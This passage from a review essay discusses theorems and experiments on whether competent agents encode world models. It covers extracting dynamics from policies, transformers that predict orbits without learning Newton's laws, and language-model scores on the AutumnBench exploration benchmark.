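With $\delta = 0.2$, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy reaches 50% of the time.

Suppose a robot arm's grasp succeeds with probability 0.7, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the arm a goal that involves ten attempts at the grasp. The arm can aim for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of these. At $r = 6$, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a good agent chooses "more". At $r = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it switches to "at most". From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability is roughly between 0.64 and 0.73. With 100 attempts, the range would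 shrink to a width of about 0.01. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the full dynamics.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, because near the switching point a wrong choice costs it little. Richens and colleagues allow for this in their bound on the error of the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

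If $P = 0.5$ and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned accurate dynamics if its performance bound holds for deep enough goals. For rare events, though, the error can be large relative to the probability. At depth 101, the first agent's error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be six times that probability.

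*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. An agent therefore can't avoid learning the dynamics by randomizing its choices.

The theorem does not apply to agents that are good only at one-step goals. If one grip works 60% of the time and another 50%, an agent that needs an immediate grasp should choose the first, and it should make the same choice if the probabilities were 99% and 2%. It has to know which grip is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for one-step goals puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

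Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose a light and a motor always switch on together. An agent can reach any goal without knowing which one powers the other, but it needs that knowledge once somebody cuts a wire. Richens and colleagues derive this difference by combining their theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt to changed environments.

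### From an extractable model to a reusable one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could be just a table that lists the right action for each situation and each goal in a fixed set. An outsider could extract the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices, but the agent could not act on a goal missing from the table.

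The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* considers an infinite table of this kind and argues that real networks have limited memory. The number of possible goals also grows extremely fast with depth, so no network could store an answer for each. However, the proof uses only a small set of goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With ten attempts per transition, an agent could pass the test by storing 20,000 first choices and a list of routes between states. This table would contain the dynamics in an awkward form, but the agent would have no planner to apply them to a new reward.

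The theorem also assumes much of the ability that retargeting is supposed to provide, since the agent must already be competent at a varied set of deep goals. It does not cover an agent trained for one reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies that case and notes that a policy optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about the environment.

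Still, the extracted probabilities could be used to plan for more than the goals the agent has mastered. They would work for any reward on the same states, including rewards for speed or gentleness that the theorem's goals can't express. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may explain why large models show abilities they weren't specifically trained for. Learning enough simple tasks may force a network to acquire knowledge that is, in principle, sufficient for many others.

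The guaranteed accuracy may be too low for planning, though. As the simulation lemma showed, a planner can lose a sizeable share of the possible reward even with an error of 0.001 per step. To guarantee that accuracy for a transition with two equally likely outcomes, an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one would have to do so at a depth of about a million. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper bound for optimal agents, which lowers the required depth to about 500.

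Lu and colleagues also object to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that for any imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal, and for any $\delta$ below 1, some sufficiently deep goal breaks the bound. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so they certify individual transitions. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at certified transitions, but it often went round in circles when the objects were at uncertified ones. The test is limited because certification requires the true transition probabilities or good estimates of them, and because the agent was already known to have a model, which it had built from its own experience and used explicitly for planning.

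They also show that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour would look competent under some wrong model of the environment. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish what the agent has learned there.

Uneven competence may harm the extracted model less in practice than in the worst case. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The extracted model's average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related theorem that assumes a limit only on the agent's average regret.

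### Extracting a model and giving it a new goal

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, went a step further by training new policies inside an extracted model. Their agents had no dynamics network. They learned only Q-values, which estimate the long-run reward of action $a$ in state $s$ for goal $g$. Accurate Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\right]$$

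Ordinary Q-learning takes the environment $P$ as given and adjusts $Q$ until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Letcher and colleagues' P-learning instead adjusts a candidate $P$ while keeping the agent's $Q$ fixed.

Suppose an action has a Q-value of 4.5, and the expression in brackets is 3, 4.5 and 6 for the three possible next states. If the environment is deterministic, the action must lead to the second state. If it is random, the action might lead to the first and third with equal chance, since 3 and 6 also average 4.5. More goals give more equations to rule out such alternatives. For finite deterministic environments, Letcher and colleagues proved that almost any single reward function is enough to determine the transitions. The exceptions are rewards that give several states the same value, as in value equivalence. For finite random environments, they proved that as many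 goals as states are enough for almost all reward functions.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on four goals, each of which rewarded only the position of the fingertip. The extracted model was very accurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.00012, even though the error of the Q-values was 0.57. They then trained policies entirely inside this model for three new goals: a more distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies came close to the best possible return in the real simulator.

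This is direct evidence that model-free training can produce a dynamics model that is useful for a new reward. But the agent itself had no way to pursue a target velocity, so the researchers had to extract the model and train a new policy in it.

The velocity goal was also a favourable choice, because a joint's velocity affects where the fingertip goes next, and an agent trained on positions therefore has to take velocity into account. P-learning could not recover the lamp in the earlier example, because Q-values for position goals would be the same whether the lamp was on or off. Letcher and colleagues' conjecture covers only variables that depend on one another.

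Agents that performed better contained more accurate models, as Richens and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Across Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between the agent's return and the extracted model's error was −0.98. In Mountain Car, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with different aims can encode similar models. This result is harder to interpret because the models also shared most of their errors, some of which may come from the extraction method.

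Richens and colleagues think extracted models could be useful for AI safety. Several safety proposals rely on an accurate predictive model to check an agent's plans, but people may not be able to build one for a complex environment. The theorem implies that they could extract one from a capable agent, and that this model would be more accurate if the agent were better at long tasks. Letcher and colleagues suggest using extracted models to audit agents, or to repurpose agents whose reward was badly specified.

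Both ideas need methods that work at scale, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested theirs on very large environments. The methods also require knowing the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model, so recovering both from behaviour requires further assumptions.

### Accurate predictions without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks use what they have learned when they adapt to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Newton's laws determine these orbits from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so a network that had learned to represent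 these variables should easily learn other quantities that depend on them.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A comparison model given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

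Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. After training on recorded games, the networks' top predictions were legal moves at least about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on many small datasets whose labels depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than an untrained network. Pretraining did help networks with other designs, such as Mamba, whose score rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

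Training a model to predict observations doesn't guarantee a reusable state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept enough information to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. This network was never trained on a reward, but decision-focused models carry a similar risk.

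These experiments measure how a network adapts, not what its activations contain. Other researchers have trained probes, small networks that read the board from an Othello model's activations. Vafa and colleagues reply that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use for new tasks. Researchers can get stronger internal evidence by changing a representation and checking whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues describe this procedure and cite work that found signs of planning in model-free agents. Those signs don't establish that the agents could plan for an unfamiliar reward.

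### Language models that explore before they get a task

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, gave large language models a test similar to Plan2Explore's zero-shot test. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules, including games and simulations of plant growth. People or models explore each world without a reward, for as long as they like, and can reset it at any time. They know what type of task will follow but not the details.

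Each world has three tasks. In the planning task, the agent has to put part of the grid into a given arrangement. In the prediction task, it sees a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing content of the last frame from six options. In the change-detection task, one of the rules changes, and the agent has to report when. Planning is the closest to retargeting, because the dynamics stay the same and only the goal is new.

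Humans scored 90.2% overall, and o3, the best of the five models in the main experiment, scored 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on change detection. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. The comparison also favors humans, because their score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt.

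Poor exploration explains part of the gap. On average, humans triggered 92.5% of a world's rules during exploration, compared with 78.4% for o3 and 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Four of the five original models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. Humans also reset the worlds more often and then tended to repeat similar actions, as someone would to test a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

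But the models had seen most of the rules in action and still failed most of the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they often kept to a rule they had inferred even after noticing evidence against it. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of each world, and it too scored well below humans on all three types of task. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks a good world model, since the agent may be bad at drawing conclusions from its model or planning with it. The benchmark measures only behaviour, so it can't separate these causes.

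Some recent agents keep a separate world model outside the language model, which avoids the question of what the language model has stored internally. In *Schema* (2026), a language model explores an unfamiliar environment and writes a program that predicts what will happen. It checks the program against its recorded experience, revises it and uses it to plan. This improved performance on three benchmarks, including the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, without changing the language model's weights. The agents also reused learned rules in new situations. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a similar agent that writes Python code for the objects in its environment and for ways of using them, and accepts an update only if the code runs.

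Other agents store what they learn less formally. The agent in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) explores without a task, then summarizes the environment's layout, objects and hidden constraints. *RSIAgent* (2026) has its agent build a memory while exploring a new digital environment, then freezes that memory and reuses it for later tasks. These designs come close to reward-free pretraining, and people can read the stored knowledge. However, the same language model explores, writes the notes and carries out the tasks, so a good score on a new task can also come from what the model knew before exploring. Measuring the contribution of the stored knowledge would require testing the same agent on the same new goals with and without it.
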